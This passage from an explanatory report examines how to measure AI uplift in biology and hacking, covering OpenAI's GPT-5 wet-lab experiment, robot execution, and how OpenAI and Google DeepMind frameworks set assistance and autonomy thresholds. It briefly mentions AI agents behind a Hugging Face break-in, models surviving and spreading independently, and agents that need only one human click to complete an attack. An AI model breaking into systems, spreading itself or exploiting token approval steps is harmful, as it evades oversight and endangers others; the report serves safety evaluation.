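An AI agent can carry out a whole cyberattack through a computer, but laboratory work involves physical tasks. The AI could make the decisions while people or robots follow its instructions. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, using a harmless version of a routine method for copying DNA.

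GPT-5 proposed changes to the method, scientists carried them out and uploaded the results, and GPT-5 used the best results to propose the next changes. It went through 44 variants of one part of the method over five rounds, and 13 variants of another part in a single round. Its instructions stayed the same throughout, and people gave it no guidance apart from clarifying questions. The improved method produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard one from the same amount of starting DNA.

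The scientists first tested each variant only once. When they retested the eight best from the five rounds, many showed smaller effects, as one would expect after picking the highest of 44 noisy measurements. The figure of 79 is more reliable because it comes from three independent repeats.

The result doesn't measure uplift, however, because OpenAI compared the new method with the standard one, not with what scientists could have achieved by putting the same effort into improving the standard one. The company called one of the two changes behind the result "unexpectedly simple", and a group of biologists with 57 variants to try may or may not have found it too.

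A trial could settle this by randomly assigning who makes the decisions. Biologists alone, GPT-5 alone, and biologists with GPT-5 would each propose the same number of changes, and technicians who did not know where a proposal came from would carry out all of them. Few uplift trials can hide the AI's involvement this way. This design is an inference from OpenAI's study.

Trained scientists did the work in that study, so it doesn't show what a novice could do under GPT-5's direction. In Active Site's trial, 17 people with AI had a workable plan for assembling DNA but still failed in the lab. To test the effects of decisions and lab skill separately, researchers could vary who decides (an expert or an AI) and who carries out the work (a novice, a technician or a robot). If novices fail under both an expert and an AI, better decisions from AI will not help them much.

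OpenAI also tested a robot that turns written instructions into laboratory work. With one of GPT-5's early improvements, the robot's yield was 2.13 times what it got with the standard method, while people's was 2.39 times. The robot's relative gain was 89 percent of people's, but its absolute yields were about ten times lower, which could decide whether a project works. For example, if the standard method gives a person 200 units of material and a robot 20, the improvement would raise the robot's yield to only about 43 units, too little for a later step that needs at least 50.

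Repetition is also much slower in the laboratory. Each round of OpenAI's experiment took one or two days, so repeating a whole project 1,000 times to measure a 2 percent success rate would be slow and expensive. Attackers face the same difficulty in repeating their attempts. CSIS describes work from August 2026 in which researchers used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and found that 16 worked, or about 5 percent. Finding those 16 took experts, specialized models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A hacking agent, by contrast, can often see immediately which of its attempts succeeded.

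For these reasons, human trials will probably stay informative longer in biology than in hacking. That could change if robots become cheap and reliable, or if attackers can pay laboratories to do the work without revealing its purpose.

### Thresholds for assistance and for autonomy

Company safety frameworks have begun to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that acts alone, but they divide the two differently. The thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework describe what an AI system might "help someone do" or "do on its own". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its misuse thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks by uplift, and covers automated AI research and loss of human control elsewhere.

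| Threshold | What the AI must be able to do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Give novices meaningful help with known threats | Assistance |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Enable an expert to create a new threat, or complete the whole process without people | Either |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them | Mostly autonomy |
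| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Attack well-defended systems without people, or from only a general goal | Autonomy |
| Google DeepMind, weapons and cyber | Give people enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | Assistance |
| Google DeepMind, AI research automation | Fully automate a research team's work at similar cost | Autonomy |

The two companies would therefore assess the same hacking agent differently. OpenAI would look at what it can do without people, and Google DeepMind at how much harm it adds compared with a world without generative AI. In principle, that added harm includes harm from more attacks as well as from better ones. A trial that gives each participant one target would be weak evidence for either company's decision.

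In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It based this on internal tests and expert assessments, and paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. A human uplift trial could have contributed little, because the Critical threshold concerns what the model does with almost no human involvement. OpenAI makes its comparison with the tools of 2021 at an earlier stage, when it chooses which dangers to track.

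Google DeepMind and OpenAI both once treated autonomy as a single category. Google DeepMind (2024) listed it beside biosecurity and cybersecurity in its first framework, and OpenAI called it "Model Autonomy". OpenAI has since split it into self-improvement, which it tracks fully, and two research topics: carrying out long sequences of actions without human direction, and surviving and spreading independently. Google DeepMind also considers a model's propensities when it decides whether the remaining risk from automated research and loss of control is acceptable. Propensities are relevant to cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where the danger came partly from what the agents tended to do.

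*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* objects to treating autonomy as all or nothing. It compares an agent that can earn money by itself with one that can do so only after a user approves one step. A test of full autonomy would rate the second agent as safer, although almost anyone could supply the approval. The same objection applies to OpenAI's phrase "without human intervention". An agent that needed a novice to click once during an attack would not meet that wording, yet it would be almost as dangerous as one that needed no help. A company could fix this by stating how much help a threshold allows, such as one hour of a novice's time, and testing whether the agent succeeds with that much.
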